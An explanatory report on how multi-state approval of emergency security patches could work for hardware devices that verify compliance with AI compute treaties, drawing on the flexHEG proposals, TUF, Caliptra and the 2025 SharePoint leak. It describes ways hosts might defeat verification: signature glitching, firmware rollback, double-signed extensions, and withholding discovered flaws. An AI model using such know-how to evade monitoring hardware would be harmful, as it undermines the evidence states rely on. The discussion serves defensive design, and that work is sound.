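# Emergency Security Patches for Treaty Verification Firmware That Several States Must Approve

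## What is verification firmware, and who approves its updates?

Verification firmware is the low-level code in a monitoring device that produces or protects evidence of treaty compliance. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would attach such devices to the specialised chips that train and run AI models, so that states could check how their rivals use those chips. Whoever controls the firmware controls the evidence, so the leading design lets a device accept new firmware only after several states have signed it. Collecting signatures takes time, but a security flaw may need to be fixed quickly. No state has yet run such devices under an AI treaty, so what is known about them comes from published designs.

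In a hypothetical treaty, two rival blocs, A and B, agree to cap the computation that goes into any single AI model. Each AI chip in both blocs' large data centres has a monitoring device that counts the chip's operations and signs the total. Country C belongs to neither bloc but relies on the same devices to know whether A and B are complying. The state or company that runs a data centre is the host. It controls the building, the power and the network, and the devices stay on its premises for years.

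Suppose a security researcher reports that a malformed network message makes the device drop part of its count before signing. A host that exploits this flaw can train a model far over the cap and still give the other parties a record with a valid signature. Engineers in bloc A write a fix of a few dozen lines within two days. The devices will not run it until enough of the approvers (here A, B and C) have signed it. Bloc B's experts want to know why they should put code from A on every AI chip they own.

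### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

Firmware is the code closest to the hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that firmware can be more secure than ordinary software, which a machine's operator can easily modify or replace, because a suitably built chip will run only firmware with the right digital signature.

Such a signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign a firmware file, the signer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does, and applies the private key to that hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature identifies who approved the code but doesn't show whether the code is any good.

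Secure boot checks the firmware's signature at start-up, and the device runs nothing that fails the check. This protection is weaker when an attacker has physical access to the device, as the host does here. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the check, which can make a bad signature pass. Designers can defend against this by, for example, performing the important steps several times and comparing the results.

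Old firmware is a subtler problem because its signature stays valid. In the opening case, a host could install the fix, wait until attention faded, and then reinstall the flawed version, which would still pass secure boot. Rollback protection prevents this by having the device store a minimum version number in secure memory and refuse any older firmware.

Attestation is a signed report from a device stating which firmware it is running. The device signs with its own private key, stored in its hardware, so a party can tell patched devices from unpatched ones remotely. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that attestation also needs rollback protection, because a host could otherwise attest to the newest version and then reinstall an older one. They add that a host might claim some of its chips were lost in transit and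 cannot report, while actually running them in a secret data centre. Country C could learn from attestation which devices still have the flaw, but not whether anyone had exploited it.

Engineers read source code, but the approvers sign a binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler makes from the source and that the device runs. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different binaries, because build tools record details such as the time and folder names. A reproducible build removes those differences, so anyone who compiles the published source gets an identical binary. Bloc B's engineers could then build A's fix themselves and compare hashes. Without a reproducible build, they would have to take A's word that the file they sign came from the code they read.

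### The flexHEG proposal

The running example in this report is a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which builds on a concept by David Dalrymple. It appeared in April 2025 as a three-part series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, and the two works by Petrie and Aarne already cited are the technical and international parts.

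In the design, each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a much smaller computer, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass. Petrie and Aarne want this processor to be a separate component because outsiders can audit a small, simple processor far more easily than a whole AI chip. Its makers can also publish its design without revealing the chip company's secrets. For existing chips, they favour rebuilding the network interface controller, which connects chips in different servers, because a large training run has to send its data through it.

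Their worked example counts operations across many chips, and the devices in the opening case could work the same way. Each guarantee processor logs the operations its own chip has performed and sends that log with any data it passes to another chip. The receiving processor merges the two logs. For each source it keeps the highest figure seen so far, because adding the figures would count the same work twice whenever data travelled back and forth. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log for a million sources would take up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes such chips normally exchange. When results leave the cluster, a signed certificate can state the total. Petrie and colleagues add that the system could condense this to a claim such as "less than X operations", so that a rival learns little more than that the host kept to the limit.

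The enclosure guards against physical interference. One option is a mesh of fine conductors in the wall, whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. If the device detects a breach, it wipes its private key so it can no longer produce signatures that others would trust. Some versions would also destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think a simpler enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for an agreement that only requires checking past use. They say nation-states can likely defeat the best existing enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

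Firmware deserves its own treatment in large part because a flaw in it is the same in every device, whereas an attacker who opens enclosures has to do it one at a time, in buildings where inspectors or cameras may be watching. Aarne and Petrie warn that a firmware flaw might allow "very fast, scalable compromises" of large numbers of devices, and that one side could gain a massive advantage over its rival very quickly. Their warning is about agreements in which the devices enforce rules as well as report on them. The risk is milder when devices only report, but it remains, since a host that can falsify one record by sending a message can falsify ten thousand the same way.

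FlexHEG devices are meant to be updatable, but the guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough designated parties have authorised it. Petrie and colleagues leave open who those parties are, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. For international use, Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major states or groups of states, and smaller states might act together as a single approver. The factory would load the approvers' public keys into each processor during assembly. Both the number of signatures an update needs and the time before a firmware version expires are adjustable.

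### Why one signature is not enough

Phones and laptops need only one signature on an update, which the manufacturer makes with its private key and the device checks with a public key. Buyers who don't trust the manufacturer can presumably buy something else, but a state under a treaty has no such choice about the devices on its chips. If one company held the only key, that company (or the government whose laws it must obey) could alter what every device reports, in its own data centres and in its rival's. It could make its own chips undercount or slow down the other side's chips. Anyone who stole the key could do the same.

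Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Whether or not this is true, a government that cannot rule out similar tampering will not let another government's agency, or a company that agency could influence, decide alone what runs on its AI chips.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that publishing everything would be enough, because someone can introduce a weakness at the design stage that reviewers cannot easily spot in the finished product. They think a detailed international review, with a justification for each design choice, could probably answer most such worries, though a sufficiently suspicious state might still insist on a new, jointly made design. They are more hopeful about firmware, since experts can check finished code for correctness much better than they can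 check a physical enclosure.

They also sketch an arrangement for blocs that cannot work together at all. Each bloc builds its own guarantee processor to the same specification, every output passes through both, and the device locks if the outputs differ. A country in C's position could trust such a device without trusting either bloc, provided the two do not collude. Aarne and Petrie suppose that the extra hardware might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which they do not consider prohibitive. The blocs would still have to coordinate updates. If a fix changed the count in one processor but not in the other, the outputs would differ and the device would lock, so A could not install such a fix before B did.

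### Why the firmware cannot stay fixed for ever

If updates cause so much suspicion, the parties might prefer firmware that nobody can change, which they could inspect once and burn into the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider a limited version of this idea, a permanent fallback mode that no later update could revoke. It would assure hosts that they could always do some minimum amount of computing. The major downside they identify is that if someone finds a security hole in the fallback version, nobody can patch it without the users' cooperation. In the opening case, those users include the hosts who might benefit from the hole.

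Verification firmware cannot realistically be free of vulnerabilities. Petrie and Aarne mention that researchers sometimes find significant vulnerabilities in trusted execution environments, the protected areas of commercial processors that do a related job today, and that some can be exploited without physical access. Aarne and Petrie expect bugs in the first flexHEG versions and propose that the earliest firmware expire after perhaps a month, so that fixes reach every device quickly. They also expect the code to need updates as AI technology changes; a rule written for one way of training models may not cover the next.

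Replacing the hardware would be slow. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI which suggests that a generation of AI chips stays useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor arrives. A flaw in unchangeable firmware could last about as long, unless the parties were willing to scrap working chips. Whoever found the flaw first could keep it secret and exploit it until the chips were replaced.

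So the devices have to accept changes, and the parties face two risks. The first is that a known flaw stays open during review. While B's experts study the fix, any host that has heard of the malformed message can use it, and the signed records everyone relies on may be worthless without looking any different. The second is that A's patch of a few dozen lines might close the hole but also open a new one that only A knows about. An emergency is a good time to try this, because reviewers are tired and under pressure to sign. More time for review makes a hidden flaw easier to catch but leaves the known one open longer.

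A may also suspect B. If B reviews a patch slowly out of caution, A may think B is using the flaw, because the two look much alike from outside.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No AI treaty with devices of this kind is in force. So far there are only designs, draft texts and, since September 2026, some official talks on related subjects.

The hardware is at an early stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that works from high-resolution measurements of power use. They outline a third-party development effort costing $10 million to $100 million and think deployment could follow in two to four years, or later if the parts do not fit existing chips easily. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation if they adopted them now, but could after about five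 years of serious effort, which would include putting purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres.

Draft treaties are more developed than the machinery needed to carry them out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China to halt the development of superintelligent AI, with verification as a key component because the parties do not trust each other. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has full articles and provides for an international agency and monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Its drafters call it an illustrative example and say they are not policymakers.

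Research in 2026 still mostly assesses options. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies mechanisms by technical feasibility and leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, although these would account for most of the difficulty in joint approval of firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives high ratings for treaty use to mechanisms including chip registries, physical inspections and power monitoring, all of which resemble what nuclear inspectors already do and depend less on code inside the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats export controls as a way to test verification before any broader agreement needs it.

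China and the United States agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's account, which includes a first meeting by November. The two sides planned to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert channel might one day be used to report a firmware flaw, but it gives neither side a say over the other's devices.

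Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement afterwards, but his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) don't include a method for checking compliance. The presidents will meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

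Some people outside the talks want them to go further. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 call by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies for the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. On November 24 a group of Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), also intended to help prepare for verification. They describe the available mechanisms as varying in maturity, and expect that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

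## How does a device check that enough states have approved?

The guarantee processor in a flexHEG device accepts new firmware once it has counted enough valid signatures from the approvers. Petrie and Aarne give the procedure in short pseudocode. Counting signatures is simple compared with deciding how many approvers there should be, how many of them must sign, and what the device does if they can't agree. No states have tried the flexHEG proposals for settling these questions. Ordinary software updates and designs for data-centre chips already use some of the same techniques, though the parties involved are seldom rivals.

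### Counting the signatures

The device works from four inputs: the firmware file, a list of signatures with a signer's name attached to each, a stored table of the approvers' public keys, and the threshold k. It then takes these steps:

1. It computes the hash of the firmware file with SHA-256, a standard hash function.
2. It takes a signature from the list and looks up the signer's name in its table. If the name isn't there, it skips the signature.
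3. If it has already counted a valid signature from that approver, it skips this one too, so nobody can vote twice.
4. It checks the signature against the hash, using the approver's public key. If the signature is valid, it counts the approver.
5. It accepts the firmware as soon as it has counted k approvers. If the list runs out first, it rejects the firmware.

Suppose the threshold is two of three, and A submits its fix with four signatures: two of its own, one it forged in B's name, and a real one from C. The device counts A once and ignores the repeat. The forgery fails in step 4, and C's signature brings the total to two, so the device accepts the fix. The forgery doesn't use up B's vote, because the device marks an approver as counted only after that approver's signature passes the check.

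This check depends on the table of keys. If one state had keys there under two names, it could vote twice. The company that designed the chip also poses a risk, because chip designers normally sign their own firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists preventing the designer from abusing this authority among the problems of untrusted hardware. If the designer's ordinary key still gave access to the device some other way, the threshold would protect very little.

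In the pseudocode, the approvers sign only the file's hash. An emergency scheme would also need signed fields for the class of patch, the date when approval expires and the group of devices that may install the patch. A device needs the class to apply a special threshold to emergency patches, the date to remove temporary fixes on time, and the group to limit a fix to trial devices.

The parties could put this information inside the firmware file, where the hash would cover it. Aarne and Petrie do intend each update to specify its own lifetime. But the device would have to read the class of patch before counting approvals, and the published procedure takes k as a number. They leave room for more elaborate rules, suggesting for example that a change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a parameter within an agreed range.

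The procedure also keeps no record of refusals. A missing signature doesn't prove that an approver refused, since the approver may have signed the file and withheld the signature. Petrie and Aarne think that showing an update was *not* signed would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the approver's private key.

An update can change the approval rules, including who the approvers are. The parties need some way to do this because keys get lost or stolen. But a patch presented as a security fix could also remove B's key from the table, and B would then have no say over any later patch. B's experts would have to check A's few dozen lines for that as well as for ordinary bugs.

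### How many approvers are enough?

Let n be the number of approvers, and suppose that up to f of them may act in bad faith. They might sign a patch that they know is malicious, or refuse to sign a good one. An approver whose private key has fallen into someone else's hands belongs in the same group. The threshold k then has to meet two conditions:

- The f bad-faith approvers must not be able to pass a patch by themselves, so k must be greater than f.
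- The remaining n − f approvers must be able to pass a good patch without them, so n − f must be at least k. This is the same as saying that n − k must be at least f.

If up to f of the n approvers may act in bad faith, the approval threshold k must be at least f + 1 and at most n − f. This is possible only if n is at least 2f + 1. Guarding against one bad-faith approver therefore takes three approvers and a threshold of two, while guarding against two takes five approvers and a threshold of three.

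| Threshold | Approvers who could pass a bad patch by acting together | Refusals that block a good patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

When the number of required signatures (k) is greater than the number of approvers who may act in bad faith (f), at least one honest approver has signed every patch that the device accepts. This does not protect against mistakes, because if the honest approver's experts missed a hidden flaw, the device will install it.

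With only two blocs, no threshold meets both conditions if either bloc might act in bad faith. In that case f is 1, so the first condition requires k to be 2 and the second requires it to be 1. With k = 1, A could install its fix tonight, but it could also install anything else. With k = 2, B can examine the fix for as long as it likes and can refuse it for no good reason.

Adding allies doesn't help. Suppose A and B each bring in friendly states until each side has s approvers that always vote together. The threshold must be more than s to stop one side from acting alone, but no more than s to let a patch through when the other side refuses, so no threshold can do both.

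Adding an approver that votes independently of both sides solves the problem. This makes 2s + 1 approvers, and a threshold of s + 1 meets both conditions. In the opening case, C could be the independent approver, with a threshold of two out of three. But C would decide every dispute between A and B, so both would have a strong reason to pressure it. And if C relies on A for its chips or its defence, B may reasonably count A and C as one bloc, which would leave only two blocs again.

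### Unanimity or a supermajority?

Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration requires every approver to sign, so k equals n and each approver has a veto. This setup gives the best available protection against a malicious patch but is the most vulnerable to obstruction, because one refusal keeps a known flaw open.

They point out that adding approvers under this rule slows agreement and lets the approver most willing to accept risk set the level of risk for everyone. With a security flaw, that approver could well be the state whose own hosts are exploiting it.

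The main alternative is to let a majority or supermajority decide, so that a security fix could go through even if one state objects. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think that even some multinational companies might have the leverage to negotiate a vote.

Major states would probably not accept being that single state. Aarne and Petrie describe how the other states could together approve firmware that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one country. Their motive might be a political quarrel, or a wish to force the leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect each major state to demand enough votes to block an update alone. They give the number needed as n − k, but blocking takes n − k + 1, because n − k refusals still leave the k signatures needed for approval.

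If a patch needs eight of ten votes, a state must hold at least three votes to block it alone. If three major states hold three votes each and a group of smaller states holds the last one, every major state has a veto and the group does not. A supermajority rule can therefore amount to requiring all the major states to agree. It would still speed up fixes a little, since nobody would have to wait for the smaller states.

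There are arguments for letting a supermajority outvote a single state. Aarne and Petrie note that this could help guard against concentration of power, and that states might agree to the rule if none of them could tell who would end up in the minority. The rule also has a practical advantage for security fixes, because an approver can't leave a vulnerability unpatched just by doing nothing.

They also give the case for embracing the veto, which lets any major party halt the system. Frontier AI development would then continue only with every major party's consent, which they think some people would find justified given what is at stake for everyone. They suggest the veto could apply to chips used for AI research, while chips that run finished models in critical systems would stay available under fixed restrictions.

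This argument applies to security patches only if the chips eventually stop when a state refuses to sign and no new version arrives. If B vetoes a patch and the devices keep running the flawed firmware, AI development continues and the evidence about it is unreliable, an outcome the other parties are unlikely to have consented to.

### Firmware that expires

In Aarne and Petrie's proposal, every firmware version expires after a limited period, for example one month at first and three months later on. The device tracks this period with an onboard clock. If it is not updated in time, it locks or falls back to a baseline mode that allows only restricted use.

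The lifetime limits how long a host can put off a fix that the approvers have already signed. If they all sign A's patch ten days into a three-month lifetime, a host that prefers the old version can keep it for about eighty more days, unless another rule, such as a minimum version in its operating licence, requires it to update sooner.

Expiry also gives every approver bargaining power. When the next version needs all the signatures, any approver can withhold its own and let the system run towards lockdown. Aarne and Petrie worry that this would make the arrangement unstable and let approvers extract excessive concessions. In the most dangerous case they describe, an approver that has already found a way around the devices on its own chips refuses to sign, so everyone else's chips lock while its own keep running.

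The proposed remedy is to let a smaller group of approvers extend the life of the current version. The rule might require only one approver's signature, or it might require a majority. An extension contains no new code, so nobody has to search it for hidden changes, and the approvers can agree quickly.

But an extension also prolongs any security flaw in the firmware. Suppose that A and B are still arguing over A's fix when the current firmware is about to expire. The approvers can either let AI chips lock in both blocs or leave a known flaw in place for another three months. Most of them would presumably choose the extension, since a lockdown does immediate and obvious harm, while nobody may know whether a host is exploiting the flaw. A state that *is* exploiting it can vote the same way and look reasonable. Shorter extensions would force the parties to face the question more often, but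 they wouldn't settle the argument about the patch.

#### Signing two things at once

Extensions also let a party cheat less visibly. Suppose every approver signs the fix, and B then secretly signs an extension for the old version and loads it in some of its own data centres. B can do this alone if an extension needs only one signature. As Aarne and Petrie point out, the devices running on the extension cannot detect that the agreed update exists. Those devices therefore keep the vulnerability, with a valid signature, after the other parties have patched theirs.

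One remedy they discuss is to require more approvers for an extension. The earlier arithmetic for k also applies to the number of signatures an extension needs. If one signature is enough, a single approver can cheat. If everyone must sign, a single approver can withhold its signature until the others meet its demands. Two blocs can't avoid both problems. With three approvers and a majority rule, two would have to collude to cheat or to block an extension, although Aarne and Petrie note that the pair could then make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome such leverage if a group used it to insist on greater safety or a fairer distribution of benefits.

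Attestation and rollback protection would help as well, though not with chips that a host claims to have lost.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest putting the approvers' private keys inside guarantee processors. The signing device would stamp each update or extension with a serial number or a time, record what it had signed, and refuse to sign two that conflict. They leave the details to further research. The parties would also need to be sure that no copy of the key existed outside the device, because an approver with a spare copy could ignore the serial numbers.

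Double signing becomes harder to prevent if updates no longer need every signature. Suppose any two of three approvers can pass an update or grant an extension. A and C sign the fix, and B and C sign an extension of the flawed version. Only C has cheated, by signing both, because B never agreed to the fix and may not even know that it passed. One cheating approver is therefore enough to leave two valid versions in use.

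A fourth independent approver closes this gap if both thresholds rise to three. Any two groups of three of the four approvers share at least two members, so one dishonest approver can no longer get two conflicting versions approved, as long as honest approvers never sign conflicting versions. Three approvers can still pass a patch if the fourth refuses. In general, guarding against both obstruction and double signing by f approvers requires at least 3f + 1 approvers in total, compared with 2f + 1 for obstruction and malicious patches alone. States that already find it hard to agree on one neutral party may object to adding a second.

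Aarne and Petrie think the parties might not need extensions at all if expired devices had a baseline mode that still allowed most work other than frontier research. But they consider such a mode technically very challenging for early devices.

### Threshold signatures in existing systems

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for secure software updates. It grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. TUF has been in development since 2009. In August 2025, *RSTUF v1.0.0 Release* (de Araujo, 2025) announced the first stable release of a service for running TUF repositories and described it as ready for production use.

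Signers in The Update Framework (TUF) sign a separate document rather than the software file itself. The document gives the file's hash and size, and has its own version number and expiry date. It can also include a "custom" field for any other information the developers want. Such a document is roughly what the flexHEG pseudocode lacks. A treaty body could use the custom field to specify the class of patch and the group of devices it is for. But TUF passes the field on without interpreting it, so the device's own code would have to enforce its contents.

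TUF also divides signing authority into roles, each with its own keys and threshold. The "targets" role approves files, and it can delegate approval of certain files to another group with a different threshold. The "root" role controls the list of valid keys, which a signature from the targets role can't change. Replacing the root keys requires signatures from a threshold of the old keys and a threshold of the new ones. If flexHEG devices separated file approval from key changes in the same way, A couldn't use the ordinary approval of a bug fix to remove B's key.

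TUF derives each signer's name from a hash of their public key, which makes it harder to enter one key under two names. This does not protect against the theft of a full threshold of root keys. In that case, TUF's specification advises users to assume that the attackers have taken over the affected machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

TUF's protection against delayed updates is especially relevant to a treaty. In a freeze attack, someone keeps sending a device old information that is still validly signed, so the device never learns of a new version. TUF counters this with a short-lived timestamp that an automated system signs repeatedly. If the latest timestamp expires before a new one arrives, the device can tell that something is wrong. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls these timestamps "by far the most controversial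 part of TUF" because they address a fairly narrow threat.

Under an AI treaty, the threat of blocked updates would be broad, because the host runs the network and may prefer the flawed firmware. TUF can't make the host deliver an update. According to its specification, anyone who can intercept a device's communications can block updates, and the device only has to detect that this is happening. The treaty's designers would still have to decide whether the device should keep working after it detects a blocked update.

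Commercial users often set low thresholds. The device-software company Foundries.io's manual page *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold* gives a default of one signature for the root role and two for production software. Such settings protect a company against a stolen key or a careless employee, but they offer little evidence about how signing would work between governments that distrust each other.

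#### Two signatures on a data-centre chip

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* comes closer to the situation of two blocs. It is an open-source design for a small security block inside data-centre chips, including AI accelerators and network controllers. Before running new firmware, the block checks that both the chip's manufacturer and its owner have approved it. Each party signs once with a conventional method and once with a method meant to withstand quantum computers. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the start-up code won't load the firmware if any of the four signatures fails.

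Either party can therefore veto an update. A manufacturer and its customer can probably accept this because both want the chip to work and stay secure. A and B would only partly share that interest, since each might gain from a flaw in the devices that monitor it.

The second signature also works as a check only if the owner has stored a hash of its key in the chip. Without that hash, the start-up code doesn't reject an unfamiliar owner key, so only the manufacturer's approval is binding. Inspectors of a treaty device would need to confirm that every approver's key was in place before the device went into service.

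For rollback protection, Caliptra stores a security version number in fuses, tiny components that the chip can change but never reset. The fuses must be able to count to at least 64, and CHIPS Alliance expects manufacturers to raise the number sparingly. If the approvers issued new firmware every month and raised the number each time, 64 steps would last a little over five years. They would do better to raise it only for fixes that close real security holes. Caliptra also has a setting that turns this protection off, which a treaty device presumably could not include.

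Another feature could expose some double signing. Caliptra can update its firmware without restarting, and it keeps a record of every version it has run since it last powered up. If a device has moved from version A to version C, a remote checker can use this record to tell whether it ran version B, known to be bad, in between. However, the record resets after a full power cycle, so a host could run the bad version, switch the machine off and on, and present a clean history.

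#### Protecting the check itself

A signature check is code, so firmware that has passed it once may be able to rewrite it. Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* presents a threshold scheme for small general-purpose microcontrollers. He recommends requiring, for example, two of three or three of five signatures, so that one rogue signer can't release firmware alone. He assumed that the keyholders were not competing with each other. A questioner asked what would stop approved firmware from overwriting the update code and the stored keys. Tolkachev replied that signature checks alone can't fully prevent this on the chip he demonstrated. The hardware has to ensure that only the trusted update component can write to those areas.

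A treaty can't rely on that assumption. If A got one malicious patch for such a chip past the reviewers, the patch could replace the table of approvers, and the device would never need B's signature again. Caliptra guards against this by keeping the checking code in read-only memory and a hash of the manufacturer's keys in fuses. The manufacturer can revoke a key from the original set but can't add a new one. FlexHEG's designers want approvers to be able to change the list by update. This is useful for a treaty that may last decades, but it gives an attacker more to target.

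A treaty device could combine the two approaches. It could keep the counting procedure in read-only memory and let only that procedure change the table of approvers, after enough of the old and new approvers had signed. But if the procedure had a flaw, the parties would have to replace the hardware, because they could not patch read-only memory even if every state approved.

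## How dangerous is the wait for approval?

While the approvers decide whether to sign a fix, every device keeps running the flawed firmware. The danger depends on who knows about the flaw and how soon they can exploit it. No state has yet had to wait for a joint signature on a fix for an AI treaty device, so the evidence comes from commercial software and network equipment.

### From discovery to installation

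The exposure window starts when someone hostile could know of a flaw and ends when the fix is running on the affected devices. In the opening case, it may have begun long before the researcher's report, for example if one of B's hosts noticed the malformed message a year earlier. The other parties usually can't tell whether this happened, so they can only shorten the part of the window that follows the report.

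| Stage | In the opening case | Effect of joint approval |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone notices that a malformed message makes the device drop part of its count | Perhaps shorter, because several states examine the code |
| Report | The finder tells people who can fix it | Longer if the parties dispute who should hear first |
| Fix | A's engineers write a few dozen lines in two days | Slightly longer, because outsiders need an explanation and a reproducible build |
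| Review | B's and C's experts study the change | Much longer |
| Signature | The approvers sign | Lasts until the k-th signature arrives |
| Installation | Hosts load the new firmware | About the same |

Ordinary updates do not go through outside review. ENISA's *Technical Advisory on Secure Update Mechanisms* (2026) describes a typical process in which the manufacturer builds and signs an update in one step. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote the advisory partly to help companies comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The Act requires manufacturers to separate security fixes from new features where feasible. Treaty approvers could insist on the same, since a fix of a few dozen lines takes less time to read on its own than inside a large release.

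### Who gains from a slow patch?

The flaw in the opening case lets a host cheat, so delay helps any host that wants to exceed the cap and the state behind that host, and it harms everyone who relies on the count. Both A and B might want the delay, because both own AI chips. The benefit builds up gradually. Aarne and Petrie think that getting around limits on AI development would take many compromised chips, and a large training run lasts weeks or months. Ten extra days might therefore hide part of a run but probably not all of it.

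If a flaw instead leaks a host's secrets, the host is the victim and its rivals gain from delay. The data that passes through the guarantee processor may include a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Some of the host's rivals are also approvers, so the states with the most to gain from stealing the model help decide how quickly the leak is fixed. According to Aarne and Petrie, extracting a powerful model may take only one compromised device. A later patch can't undo the theft, so even a short delay could allow most of the damage.

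The host has some protection against leaks while it waits, because it runs the network and can block suspicious traffic or disconnect the affected machines. The other states have no such defence against a host that cheats.

Other flaws could let anyone who can reach a device disable it, for example by setting off the tamper response that wipes its key. If A and B own similar numbers of AI chips, both have good reason to sign the fix quickly. A state that has few chips, or whose chips are mostly of a type the flaw doesn't affect, would lose less from an attack and may be in no hurry. This kind of flaw would be most useful in a crisis, when one side could switch off the other's AI chips, so a state that found it might save it for years.

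A single flaw can do all of these things if it lets an attacker run any code on the guarantee processor. B might then be both a likely victim and a likely attacker, and A couldn't work out from B's interests whether B was stalling.

#### Why a state might keep a flaw to itself

Reporting a flaw protects a state's own devices but also gives up a way into everyone else's. Governments already face this choice with ordinary software. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by Recorded Future, describes how they weigh public safety against a flaw's intelligence or military value. In the United States, officials do this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Recorded Future says generally favours disclosure. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) points out that the United States and China both have supply chains for obtaining zero-days, which are flaws that attackers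 can use before the maker has a fix.

A state that keeps a flaw secret can sometimes still protect itself. If state A finds a flaw that leaks secrets, it can quietly filter the dangerous messages at its own data centres and leave state B's exposed. The main risk for A is that somebody else finds the same flaw and spots the filter or reports the problem. AI tools make a second discovery more likely, which gives A a reason to report the flaw early but also a reason to exploit it while it still works.

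Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for attempts to get around flexHEG devices and probably report them to the international body, much as they do with nuclear weapons technology. This seems plausible when an agency catches a rival cheating, because exposing the rival serves its own government. An agency that finds a flaw no one has exploited has much less reason to report it, and the people who find it may also be responsible for breaking into the rival's systems.

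### Review tells every approver about the flaw

To judge a fix, an approver's experts have to see what it changes. The changed lines show where the flaw is, and a competent engineer can often work back from them to an attack. When A sends its patch to B and C, no device has the fix yet, and both states can often learn from the patch how to make the devices undercount.

A company that signs its own updates can keep the flaw secret until customers can install the patch. Attackers can still study the patch after its release, but careful customers can already protect themselves. Under joint approval, attackers may get the patch before anyone can install it. B could tell its hosts about the malformed message on the day the review starts, if they didn't already know.

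#### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

Microsoft has run into a similar problem with its Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies early details of flaws so they can protect their customers. According to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), the programme had about 100 partners, at least 19 of them Chinese. Most partners heard about a patch 24 hours before its release, but a smaller, vetted group could hear up to two weeks before.

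In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software, at a hacking competition in Berlin. Microsoft planned to release a fix on July 8. It notified MAPP members of the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, as Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*.

Attackers began trying to exploit flaws in on-premises SharePoint servers before the fix was out. *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the earliest attempts Microsoft found to July 7. It attributes the attacks to two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and to a third group that Microsoft believes, with moderate confidence, is based in China. The Wire China lists hospitals, national laboratories and the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons among the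 targets.

The attacks began so soon after the notifications that Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought a MAPP partner had leaked the details, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. Suspicion fell on the Chinese partners. The Wire China found that 12 of the 19 were official "technical support units" of a vulnerability database run by China's Ministry of State Security, its foreign intelligence service. Ten of those 12 were in the top tier, whose members supply at least 20 flaws a year. Microsoft had also expelled a Chinese partner in 2012 for disclosing a major Windows flaw.

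Another possible explanation is that the attackers found the method themselves, perhaps with an AI model, as Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable suggested in remarks quoted by Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*. One researcher used Google's Gemini to help identify part of the attack, and a German company had reproduced the whole attack by July 14, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770 Frequently Asked Questions About Zero-Day SharePoint Vulnerability Exploitation* (2025). But that was six days after the planned release of the fix, when outsiders could have learned from the patch. The German result is therefore weak evidence of what attackers could have done unaided by July 7.

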